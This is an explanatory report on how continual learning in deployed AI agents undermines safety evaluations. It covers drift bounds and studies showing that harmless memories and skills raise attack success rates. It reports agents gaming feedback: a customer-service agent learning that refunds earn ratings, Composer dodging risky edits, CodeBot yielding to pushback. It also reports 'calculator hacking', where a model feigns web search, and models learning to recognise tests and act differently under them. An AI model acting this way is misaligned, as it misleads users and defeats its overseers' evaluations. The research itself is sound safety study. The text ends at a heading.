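# Evaluating AI agents whose behaviour keeps changing after deployment

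## What changes in an AI agent after it is deployed?

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks by taking actions as well as by giving answers. It can read files, run programs, send messages and fill in web forms. Most agents today are built around a large language model, which produces text piece by piece from the text it receives. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces. Everything the model can take into account at one time, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents, has to fit into its context window. Developers add tools, such as a browser or a payment service, and often a memory, which is stored text that outlasts a conversation and that the system can bring back into the context window later. Together these parts determine the agent's policy, the usually probabilistic rule it uses to choose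 an action in each situation.

Developers and government institutes test agents before release, for instance to find out whether they will help with a cyberattack. Many agents keep changing after they are tested, some because they learn from their users, and researchers have begun to ask how long the safety results still apply.

### Why developers freeze a model before testing it

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a 2026 essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The developer trains a model and fixes its weights, evaluators test it, and the developer releases it. In the essay's example, evaluators check whether an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, refuses to write malware, how far it can help exploit known vulnerabilities, and whether the code it writes is secure by default.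 The results apply to the model customers use because it is the same one the evaluators tested. When the developer later trains a second version on what users reported, evaluators repeat the tests on that version.

Inferring a model's later behaviour from its test results relies on two regularities, which *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) calls temporal and user invariance. A given input produces the same distribution of outputs whenever it arrives and whoever sends it. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs can differ even when nothing has changed, but the odds of each output stay the same. A few hundred test answers collected in March are then a fair sample of what the same questions will produce in June. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (Chan, 2025) points out that model cards, the documents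 in which developers publish test results alongside a new model, also depend on this, since they describe a static model at release.

The useful unit for testing is a snapshot, a copy of an agent's weights, memory, tools and instructions fixed at one moment. If the agent is frozen after release, one snapshot represents every copy in use. This is no longer true once each deployed instance (a running copy with its own history of users and tasks) starts to learn from that history. Two instances that were identical at release will then diverge because different people gave them different work.

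### Four levels, from frozen to self-modifying

Continual learning is learning during use. Pacchiardi and colleagues classify systems by where they store what they learn, which also determines how long it lasts. A frozen system does not learn during use. For example, a frozen office assistant that pays suppliers' invoices asks an employee to confirm each payment, and it is as likely to ask on the thousandth invoice as on the first.

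At the first level, CL1, the system learns within a single session, or context window. For example, if an employee mentions that bills under €200 need no confirmation, the assistant pays them straight away for the rest of that conversation. In a new session, the remark is no longer in the context window, so the assistant asks for confirmation again.

CL2 adds a store that survives the end of the session, such as a memory, a folder of files or a searchable database, but leaves the assistant's weights unchanged. The assistant writes the remark into its notes. A week later, in a new conversation, it retrieves the note and pays a €150 bill without being asked. It may also save the steps that worked as a skill file, a reusable set of instructions for one kind of task.

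At CL3, experience changes the system's own parameters, usually the weights, though Pacchiardi and colleagues also count changes to the agent's architecture. Suppose a training process treats every payment that nobody complained about as a success and adjusts the weights to make such outcomes more likely. After a few thousand invoices, the assistant asks less often, even though its notes contain no instruction to do so.

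One assistant can learn in all three ways at once. Its stored notes and weights may be specific to one user or shared by everyone. If the whole firm shares one memory, one employee's remark about small bills can change how the assistant handles invoices for colleagues who never heard it.

Notes are easier to correct than weights because an administrator can delete a bad note, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove one harmful pattern from a model's weights. For that reason, the Oxford Martin essay reserves the term "continual learning" for changes to the weights and treats memory as only lookup. This definition is useful for repairing a system but less useful for evaluating one, because an assistant that has stopped asking before it pays has changed its behaviour whether the cause is in its memory or its weights. The same essay, published in January 2026, describes every interaction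 with a deployed model as starting fresh. That was true of the weights, but ChatGPT had been carrying memories between conversations since April 2024.

### The state notation

Pacchiardi and colleagues cover all the levels with one expression. Let x be the input, say an invoice with a request to pay it. Let z be the system's internal state: everything that it carries over from experience, including earlier messages, memories and weights. The output y is a draw from

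p(· | z, x),

the probability distribution over possible outputs, given the state and the input. After each turn, an update rule produces the next state from the current one, the input, the output, and the feedback r that comes back from the environment (users, other AI systems, anything outside the system). With U for that rule and t for the turn,

zₜ₊₁ = U(zₜ, xₜ, yₜ, rₜ).

In a frozen system z keeps its starting value z₀ for good, so the output depends on x alone.

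Suppose that in state z₀ the assistant asks for confirmation of a €150 invoice with probability 0.95. The employee then makes the remark about small bills, the state becomes z₁, and the probability for the same invoice falls to 0.05. An evaluator who tested at z₀ measured 0.95 correctly, but that measurement gives almost no information about U, and the later probability depends on both U and what the employee said.

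Where to draw the line between x and z is partly a choice. If the note counts as part of the input, a CL1 or CL2 system remains the same fixed function. This view is convenient because an evaluator who has copied the weights, the tools and the whole memory can rerun the agent as it was when the copy was made, but it does not help predict which notes the agent will hold later.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) divide the state more finely in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey dated 2 October 2026. They write the agent at step t as Aₜ = (Θₜ, Mₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ). For the office assistant, Θ is the model's weights, M the notes and the current conversation, T the payment tool and the skill files, and W the workflow, such as a rule that sends large invoices to a second agent for checking. They also split the update rule into steps. An experience yields candidate updates, a selection step picks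 one or none of them, and a further step commits the chosen update to the agent's state. Separating these steps shows where things can go wrong without any attacker. For example, the assistant might keep a note that sped up one payment and apply it to every later invoice, although one success is weak evidence that the note suits them all.

### Three causes of changed behaviour

An AI agent's behaviour may change after deployment because the agent has learned, because its developer has changed it, or because its circumstances have changed. The developer may have released a new model, rewritten the standing instructions or added a tool. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count new releases or one-off retraining as continual learning, because someone decides on each of them. New releases used to be fairly rare: in 2025 Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain observed in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*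 that most providers put out a new model only every few months. Outside the agent, users may bring new kinds of work, laws and prices may change, and the other agents it deals with may behave differently, perhaps because they are learning too.

Evaluators have to detect each of these causes differently. A developer knows the date of its own update and can test beforehand. Learning in use has no release date, and a change in the world may leave no trace inside the agent. The causes also affect one another. If the assistant stops asking for confirmation, employees may stop reading invoices before forwarding them, and the invoices it receives get worse. Its inputs are then non-stationary, meaning that their probability distribution changes over time, partly because of the assistant's own outputs.

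Three terms keep the resulting changes apart:

- Behavioural drift is change over time in what an agent does when given the same inputs. In January the assistant asked before paying a certain €150 invoice; in June, given an identical one, it pays.
- Input drift is change over time in the inputs an agent receives. The firm opens an office in Kraków and a third of the invoices now arrive in Polish.
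- Concept drift is change over time in the relation between an input and its correct output. The finance department lowers the limit for unconfirmed payments from €200 to €100, so paying the €150 invoice unasked was right last week and is wrong now.

Behavioural drift is a change in p(· | z, x) for a fixed x. The other two changes can happen while z stays the same. Chan's example of a changing ground truth is traffic law, which may require an unchanged car to drive differently in 2030 than in 2025.

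Behavioural drift is not a fault in itself, and sometimes an agent fails because its behaviour hasn't changed. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement about ChatGPT's memory, gives the example of a user who has returned home to California from a trip to Singapore and asks for takeaway that is still open tonight. With an outdated memory, ChatGPT recommends places in Singapore. OpenAI's newer system updates the memory after the trip, changing it from a future visit to a past one, so the same request brings up restaurants near the user's home. A test that required the same answer to the same request would count this correction as a defect.

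### What products on sale in 2026 actually learn

Every ordinary chat assistant learns within a session, and stored memory is now nearly as common. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, in April 2024, saved a note during a conversation when the user gave a strong cue, typically an instruction to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that writes memories from past chats by itself. In June 2026 it began to release a version that builds on dreaming and synthesises memory from many conversations, for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Much of the state z now changes without any instruction from the user.

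This makes it harder to take a snapshot of an agent. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but OpenAI warns on a help page that the summary may not include every detail or source the memory can draw on. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often but leaves the fact's original source in place. An evaluator who copied only the summary would be testing a somewhat different agent.

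Personal agents take this design further. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent with its own virtual computer that learns from conversations, acts on details a person mentioned only once, and forgets particular things on request. Meta may also use those conversations to train its models unless the user opts out. One chat can therefore change that person's Muse through memory, and may also change everyone's through a later model, which counts as a developer's update.

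OpenAI launched its personal agents, Dots, on 29 September 2026. In *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of the announcement, OpenAI describes them as running on its GPT-6 Astra model and continuously learning a user's preferences and standards from feedback. By 2 December, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, they were available worldwide on the Plus subscription. The journalist John Voorhees, who tried one in its first week, reports in *OpenAI's Dots* (2026) that each user has a single Dot with one unbroken conversation and its own Linux machine. It starts with access to nothing else and asks for further permissions as tasks require them. After a month of use, the same request from the same user can therefore lead to actions that were impossible on the first day, even if the model's inclinations haven't changed. Notes, files and a growing list of permissions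 would be enough to produce all of these changes without new weights.

In a 2025 talk, Chan described a hypothetical world in which half of all adults have an assistant that keeps learning about their lives. Products of roughly this kind now exist, at least as far as memory goes. Chan also asked how many separate models there would be, how often they would update and how large each update would be. In the case of memory, each user already has a separate version that could change after any conversation, which makes testing harder.

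Changes to an agent's weights after deployment, by contrast, are still mainly a subject of research. Pacchiardi and colleagues list them as such, and in October 2026 Chen and colleagues still describe deployed language models as largely static. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Oak Lab, the company that the reinforcement-learning pioneer Sutton founded with Javed, aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. At least one important exception is already in use, in the code editor Cursor.

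Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. By 2025 it was handling over 400 million requests a day, and the company was retraining it on which suggestions people accepted. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the principle with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so a model that maximises reward will show a suggestion only when p exceeds 25%. Training makes well-rewarded actions more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher. The method works only on data from the current version of the model, so Cursor released a new version and collected new data every one and a half to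 two hours. An evaluator's test results also become outdated when the weights change.

The company then applied the approach to Composer, its agent for writing and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from users' sessions, turns the users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs automatic tests on the new version and releases it if there is no significant regression. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits survived in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalised for code it did not write, and its rate of editing fell. Staff noticed this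 unwanted behaviour through monitoring and changed the reward.

Cursor did update Composer's weights using data from its use, but it froze and tested each version before release, and everyone who received a given version got the same one. In the Oxford Martin essay, by contrast, each correction from a user alters CodeBot's running model. A test result now described the current Composer for hours rather than months, which leaves room for automatic test suites but hardly any for weeks of probing by experts. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues were also exploring versions tailored to particular organisations, in which case a test of one customer's Composer would no longer apply to another's.

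## What must be true for an old safety result to cover a later agent?

Suppose an evaluator runs the invoice assistant on 3,000 test invoices in March, and it never pays one that it should have refused. In June the firm wants to know how often the assistant makes such payments now. The evaluator measured R₀, the failure rate of one snapshot on one set of inputs, but the firm needs Rₜ, the failure rate of the deployed instance on the invoices that arrive at time t. Inferring Rₜ from R₀ requires premises that the March test cannot establish.

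The June assistant must be the same as the snapshot, or someone must be able to put an upper limit on the difference. June's invoices must resemble the test invoices. The assistant must also have behaved under test as it would have behaved at work on the same day.

Statistical methods for testing AI systems usually assume the first two premises. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, give developers a rule for when to stop testing. The rule puts an upper limit on the chance that the next task will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen yet, and the limit stays valid however often the developer checks it. The tasks must be drawn independently from one fixed distribution, though an extension allows for known differences between test tasks and real ones. Under these assumptions, the chance of a new kind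 of failure can only fall as testing goes on. If the agent learns after testing stops, it can acquire new kinds of failure and the chance can rise again. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), which presents a method for controlling risk in tool-using agents, makes the general point that no procedure can certify the old level of risk after the distribution drifts without some assumption that links the old distribution to the new one.

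The premise that tests represent real use is doubtful even on the day of the test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, break it into several assumptions. Evaluators must have thought of every relevant way the system could cause harm, and they must have drawn out its full abilities. A system that fails a test task must be unable to do the dangerous task that the test stands for. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well, and want regulators to require them to try. Learning adds to the difficulty, because an assistant that gains access to a new payment service in May might then have a route to harm that nobody considered when it was tested in March.

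### The drift bound

If the test did represent use, we can derive a limit on how much the failure rate has risen since. The derivation uses the total variation distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives two equivalent definitions. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. It is also the smallest possible share of mismatches when draws from one distribution are paired with draws from the other. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never overlap. If no invoices were in Polish in March, a third are in June, and the rest are distributed as before, the distance between the two months' invoices is 1/3. If the assistant used to ask before paying a certain invoice with probability 0.95, now asks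 with probability 0.05, and otherwise pays without asking, the distance between its old and new responses to that invoice is 0.90.

Write P₀ for the distribution of test inputs and Pₜ for that of current ones. For an input x, let p₀(· | x) be the snapshot's distribution of responses and pₜ(· | x) the current agent's. Score each response 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't, so that the failure rate is the average score. Now let R* be the failure rate that the March snapshot would have on June's invoices. Then

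Rₜ − R₀ = (R* − R₀) + (Rₜ − R*).

In the first bracket, the agent is the same and only the inputs differ. Suppose we pair March invoices with June invoices so that as many pairs as possible match. The snapshot is equally likely to fail on both invoices in a matching pair, and its probability of failure differs by at most 1 between the invoices in any other pair. So its average probability of failure can rise by at most the share of mismatched pairs, TV(P₀, Pₜ). *MMLA* (2026), a proposed design for agents that adapt through memory, uses the same fact about scores between 0 and 1.

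In the second bracket the inputs are the same and the agent differs. For any one invoice, the probability of a harmful response can rise by at most the distance between the old and new response distributions. Let D be the average of that distance over June's invoices. Adding the two limits gives

Rₜ ≤ R₀ + TV(P₀, Pₜ) + D.

This assumes that the definition of harm has stayed the same. If the rules change, as with the finance department's new, lower limit for unconfirmed payments, the bound needs another term equal to the share of June's responses that were acceptable under the old rule but are failures under the new one.

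*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives a well-known earlier bound of this kind. It covers a classifier, such as a spam filter, that learns from one group's email and then sorts another's. The classifier's error on the second group's email is at most its error on the first group's, plus a distance between the two sets of inputs (twice the total variation distance as defined here), plus the difference between the two groups' correct labels. The classifier does not change between the two settings, so the bound has no counterpart to D, the term that learning in use adds.

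An agent's "response" may be a sequence of a hundred actions, and small shifts in each can add up. If every action can shift by 0.1%, whatever came before it, the whole sequence can shift by as much as 9.5%. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) finds the same weakness in a statistical check on AI workflows. The check's guarantee holds under a little drift per step over a short task, but not over an arbitrarily long one.

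### Three thousand trials without a failure

If the assistant's true failure rate were R, the chance of no failures in 3,000 independent trials would be (1 − R)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% at R = 0.1%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that R₀ is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n.

Suppose that by June the distribution of invoices is unchanged but the assistant's responses have shifted by 1%, so D = 0.01. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% in March to 1.1% in June, or from 1,000 to 11,000 wrong payments per million invoices.

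A larger test in March would hardly have lowered the June bound. With 30,000 clean trials instead of 3,000, the bound would be 1.01%. Almost all of that comes from the drift, which testing before release cannot reduce.

### Why proving that drift is small can cost as much as a new test

The firm may not save money by showing that the assistant has barely changed, because this can take as many runs as a new safety test. Suppose the June assistant is identical to the March snapshot except that, one time in a thousand, it sends the money to the wrong account. D is then 0.001. An evaluator who can only run the assistant and look at its outputs needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing this error at least once. But if 3,000 runs of the June assistant are clean, the evaluator can already put a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate, without adding a drift term.

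The same is true under a looser standard. Ruling out a new fault that occurs 1% of the time takes about 300 runs, and 300 clean runs support an upper bound of 1% without the old result. That is slightly tighter than the 1.1% the firm would get by combining the old result with proof that the drift was small.

These figures are a minimum, since the evaluator in the example knows which fault to look for. Ben-David and colleagues note that nobody can accurately estimate this kind of distance from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. For example, two long emails are almost never identical, so even two samples from the same unchanged assistant would have hardly any in common.

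A developer who has both versions of a model can bound the total variation distance more cheaply. It can compute the probability that each version gives to the same response and average the logarithm of the ratio, which gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). Nobody has to judge whether a response is harmful, which saves a lot of money when the judges are experts. However, guaranteeing a distance of at most 1% this way requires a KL divergence of at most 0.0002, and MMLA's version of the bound adds up the distances from successive updates. After 100 updates that each use the full 1%, the bound reaches 100% and no longer rules anything out. A model updated every five hours, like Cursor's Composer, could reach that point in three weeks. The sum assumes that every update shifts the model's behaviour in the same direction, though some may cancel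 out.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar evaluation burden for agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools around a fixed model. Under its rule, an agent adopts a change only if the measured gain on tasks it used to fail exceeds the largest loss allowed on tasks it used to do well, with a margin for measurement error. The evaluator has to refresh the reference data after each adoption. If users' tasks drift, the accumulated drift, measured as total variation distance, is subtracted from the guaranteed improvement. As the agent improves, the remaining gains get smaller and can take more and more evaluation to confirm. The paper is about performance, but a firm that wants to confirm a very low failure rate after every small change has the same problem.

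### How far the bound can be from the actual change

Total variation counts every difference, whether or not it matters for safety. If the assistant starts opening its emails with "Hello" instead of "Dear", D may be close to 1, which makes the bound useless even though the assistant still pays the same invoices. The arrival of Polish invoices adds 33 percentage points to the bound even if the assistant handles them perfectly.

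Ben-David and colleagues call the measure overly strict for this reason. They replace it with one that counts only differences relevant to the type of classifier in question. To estimate the basic form of this new measure, one trains such a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier does no better than chance, the distance is near zero. For a safety result, the narrowest useful comparison would count only the difference in the probability of a harmful response. But that difference is the change in the failure rate, so measuring it requires a new test.

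OpenAI has published evidence on how much failure rates change in practice. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. They graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and, after release, compared the predicted rates with the rates in actual use. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

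For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues could separate the error caused by using older conversations from the error caused by imperfect test conditions. With perfect test conditions, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. These failures are rare, at most a few dozen per 100,000 conversations for the worst forecast. The drift bound allows 1,000 extra failures per 100,000 when the inputs shift by 1%, so in this case it would have given far too high an estimate of the effect of changing inputs.

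The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the error to differences between the test environment and the live product, so the premise that failed was that the test represented real use. Drift could also cause an increase this large by changing only about 0.03% of responses. A firm that proved D to be below 1% would therefore have learned almost nothing about a failure this rare.

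Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with a simple assumption that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common with GPT-5.4 as with the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds but no better on average. It did better mainly on kinds whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer for 8 of 11. An old result can therefore be a good guess even about a different model, but someone who has only the old result cannot tell which rates have changed.

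### Barez's argument that evaluations expire

Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in January 2026, argues that once a model learns from its users, its evaluation has a "half-life", meaning that after enough learning the report no longer describes the deployed system. Three scenarios cover six months of learning by CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant, with no attacker involved.

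In the first, CodeBot works with security researchers who legitimately discuss vulnerabilities, and it gets better at exploiting such flaws. The old capability test now understates what it can do. In the second, users push back when CodeBot refuses a request. Many of them, such as professionals testing their own company's defences, have good reason to. The update rule rewards user satisfaction, so CodeBot gives way more often. In the third, CodeBot learns to recognise signs of a test, such as formal wording and systematic probing, and behaves more cautiously when it sees them.

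The first two scenarios increase D, but D is an average over all requests, so it can stay small even when behaviour changes a lot on a few of them. Suppose users push back in 2% of requests, and CodeBot's refusal rate on those requests falls from 90% to 60%. If nothing else changes, D is 0.02 × 0.30, or 0.6%, although the refusal rate has fallen by 30 percentage points on the requests that matter most. To detect that fall, an evaluator needs a probe set (a fixed set of test inputs for successive snapshots) made up of such requests.

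Learning to recognise tests does more damage, because tests then no longer represent use. Repeating the test gives a reassuring result every time, and so does measuring D on test inputs. Models can already tell many tests from real work. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. This shows that the model can recognise tests when asked, not that it behaves differently in them, but if later learning rewarded such a difference, the model would have plenty of cues to use. Barez also warns that when a model never stops learning, frequent tests become part of what it learns from.

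The essay gives no figure for the half-life and acknowledges that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models. Zhang and Esposito (2026) provide a rough figure for one commercial product in *Reliability of AI Agents*, a study of an agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Reviewers scored 2,611 of its interviews between March and August 2026, and the firm logged three updates in that time. Much of the change in measured reliability happened between updates. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without evaluation or an update, the uncertainty about the agent's reliability would be as large as the biggest change they observed around any update. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1 to 21 weeks.

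The idea of a half-life fits this case imperfectly. The agent became more reliable overall, so an old score could be too low. Its behaviour also changed in a few steps rather than decaying steadily, so the five-week figure does not guarantee that a score will stay valid for four weeks. Learning may not have caused the changes. The firm may have changed a setting without logging it, the supplier of the underlying model may have altered it under the same name, or the mix of candidates may have shifted. The data cannot separate these explanations, and all three could equally affect an agent that never learns.

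### Is a frozen agent safer?

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that forbidding an agent to learn after deployment, in order to keep its safety results valid, makes it no safer in practice. They are writing about agents trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a numerical reward. Their reason is that the world keeps changing around a fixed policy. The agent's own actions alter its surroundings, as when a ride-hailing service sends a driver across town and has one fewer in the centre. Conditions also change for outside reasons, such as the seasons or wear in a machine. The people in charge revise their goals, and situations arise that never came up in training. A fixed policy then either performs worse or needs people to step in, and Behdin and colleagues regard both as risks.

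Behdin and colleagues used a simulated pendulum to show that an agent's performance can decline even when its policy stays the same. The agent has to swing a rod upright and keep it there while friction in the joint grows, as if it were rusting. The researchers copied the learning agent every 30,000 steps and ran each copy without further learning. On an ordinary pendulum, the later copies did as well as the agent that kept learning. On the rusting one, they got worse because they had never learned to push hard enough, while the learning agent kept the rod up. The agent observes the rod's position and speed but not the friction, so the same observation comes to require a stronger push. This change is called concept drift.

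The drift bound supports part of this argument, because freezing the whole agent sets D to zero. But the input term and the term for a changed definition of harm remain, so Barez's statement that a frozen CodeBot's evaluation stays valid until the next version is too strong. If programmers start using CodeBot for a kind of software that the test left out, its failure rate can rise even though its weights haven't changed.

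Freezing only the weights achieves even less. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes agents that pair a fixed model with a shared external memory and learn from signals such as whether a worker had to edit a draft. One reason it gives is that every change to the weights would require new evaluation and safety checks. New memories also change an agent's responses, so D can grow without any of those checks.

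Behdin and colleagues' claim that fixed policies are no safer goes further than their evidence. The pendulum's reward measures everything its designers care about. They limit their argument to cases with a trustworthy reward signal, but their examples of reliable feedback are clicks, revenue and the rate at which users accept suggestions. A programmer may accept insecure code. In the scenario where CodeBot stops refusing, it has plenty of this kind of feedback, and the feedback gradually causes the change. Their main commercial success, Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders, shows that continual learning can pay, as it brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. Lyft also ran extensive experiments, alternating between policies in live use, before it released the system worldwide.

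The bound does not show which agent is safer, because it adds D whether learning has made harm more likely or less. On the rusting pendulum, learning keeps the rod upright but also loosens the bound, because it moves the agent away from its old policy. Freezing reliably improves the evidence. One new test on June's inputs covers every identical copy of a frozen agent until the inputs or the rules change again, whereas instances that learn separately each have their own D. Developers can also alternate between learning and freezing, as Cursor does with Composer, but they have to test again before every release.

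## Do agents become less safe as they learn from ordinary work?

The drift bound cannot show whether learning makes an agent more or less safe. Researchers have tested this by letting agents learn from harmless tasks and then giving them harmful requests. In most of these experiments, the agents carried out more harmful requests after learning than before, although nobody had attacked them. The size of the increase varies widely, and in some settings safety stayed the same or improved.

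In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use the term "misevolution" for cases where an agent's own learning takes it in a direction nobody intended, with undesirable or harmful results. They looked for it in the agent's model weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows to handle a task).

### Memories of successful work

To test the effect of memory, Shao and colleagues used SE-Agent, a coding agent that writes down strategies from its past attempts and rereads them before later tasks. They ran it on Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open-weight model, and gave it three rounds of real software bugs to fix. They then asked it for malicious programs. Without the memory, the agent refused 99.4% of these requests and carried out 0.6% (its attack success rate). With the same weights but the strategies in its context window, it refused 54.4% and carried out 20.6%.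 In the remaining 25%, it neither refused nor produced what was requested.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, ran a broader experiment with seven models. Some agents practised on long tasks on simulated websites and others on chores in a simulated household. All the practice tasks were harmless. The agents turned their experience into short notes and retrieved the three most relevant ones for each new task. In the first version, the researchers built this memory from a fixed set of past tasks and froze it. They measured attack success on two sets of harmful web requests, BrowserART and Agent-SafetyBench, and one set of harmful household requests, SafeAgentBench.

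Attack success rate (%) before and after learning from harmless tasks, as measured by Zhao and colleagues:

| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
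| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

All 21 comparisons go in the same direction. Some of the differences are small enough that, on their own, they could be due to chance. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out six more of BrowserART's 100 harmful requests. But chance is a much less likely explanation for the whole table.

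In the second version, the agents kept adding notes as they worked, and the researchers tested them every 20 steps. Attack success rose sharply at first and then levelled off, and no model returned to its starting level. In longer runs of about 800 steps, safety declined further. Testing before release would have missed these changes, but testing soon after the agents began to learn would have detected much of the decline.

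### Why harmless notes make refusals rarer

Longer prompts can make a model behave worse whatever they contain. To test whether length explained the increase in attack success, Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with an equal amount of extra text in the agent's standing instructions. On BrowserART, GPT-4o's attack success rate was 37% before learning, 51% with the notes and 38% with the extra text. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 17%, 22% and 17%. The content of the notes therefore accounts for nearly all of the increase.

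Their explanation is that the notes teach the agent to act. Every practice task was harmless, so the notes record how to get things done and almost never a case where the agent should have stopped. A note on lighting the stove helps the agent cook, but it also helps when someone asks it to start a fire. Retrieving more notes at a time made the agents even less safe, though each note was harmless.

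The researchers also read the cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In some, the agent had previously failed to write its actions in the required format, and the notes showed it how. This was the main cause of the change in 38.9% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the household tests, and in 9.1% on BrowserART. The earlier runs had counted as safe because the agent was incompetent, so part of the household increase reflects new ability rather than a loss of caution, though the result is the same for anyone at risk from the agent.

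Zhang, Shen and colleagues (November 2026) reported a similar experiment on five smaller models, including GPT-5.4-nano, in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* They gave the agents skill files distilled from successful harmless tasks. On average across three benchmarks, the skills raised both accuracy on harmless tasks and the unsafe action rate by 10.3 percentage points. The unsafe action rate is the share of harmful requests on which the agent took at least one action that broke the safety rules.

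Their control conditions support the explanation that the agents had learned to act. Without skills, the unsafe action rate averaged 43.1% over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Adding skills drawn at random from the same library barely changed the rate (43.4%), while adding skills that matched the request raised it to 53.4%. For one model, Qwen3-30B, the researchers also deleted the step-by-step procedures from the matched skills but kept the descriptions. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that need several tool calls, its unsafe action rate then fell from 30.7% to 16.8%, below the 22.8% it had with no skills.

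Skills written by human experts had much the same effect, raising the unsafe action rate by 12.7 points, so an agent can become less safe without learning anything itself. When the agents refined their skills for 100 steps, using feedback only from harmless tasks, accuracy rose by a further 9.6 points and the unsafe action rate by a further 4.9.

### The refund that earned a high rating

An agent can also learn to get good ratings without doing what its designers wanted. In reinforcement learning, this is called reward hacking. Shao and colleagues describe a version that happens after release, without any training, which they call deployment-time reward hacking. The agent's memory holds past actions and the feedback they received, and the agent repeats the actions that received good feedback.

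In one experiment, a simulated customer-service agent ran for 100 rounds and answered 10 test queries after every 10 rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted a refund to a customer with an unreasonable request, and the customer had given it a high rating. From then on, it associated refunds with high ratings. Refunds do usually please customers, but the shop wants to satisfy them at a reasonable cost.

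With only ten queries and a single simulated history, the exact round means little. The suddenness of the change is more informative. Results were stable up to round 50, with no sign of what would happen by round 60, so it is risky to extrapolate from past tests.

To compare models, the researchers wrote 40 such histories covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one medical case, the history favoured reassurance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro advised a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Across seven models, the average rate of unsafe responses was 71.8% with the histories and zero without them. Since the researchers wrote the histories to make a bad shortcut look successful, the figure measures how readily models follow such a pattern, not how often real customers would create one. *MemEvoBench* (2026) similarly found that biased user feedback made behaviour less safe over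 time in tests of nine models whose memories contained misleading material.

### Personal preferences that leak into work

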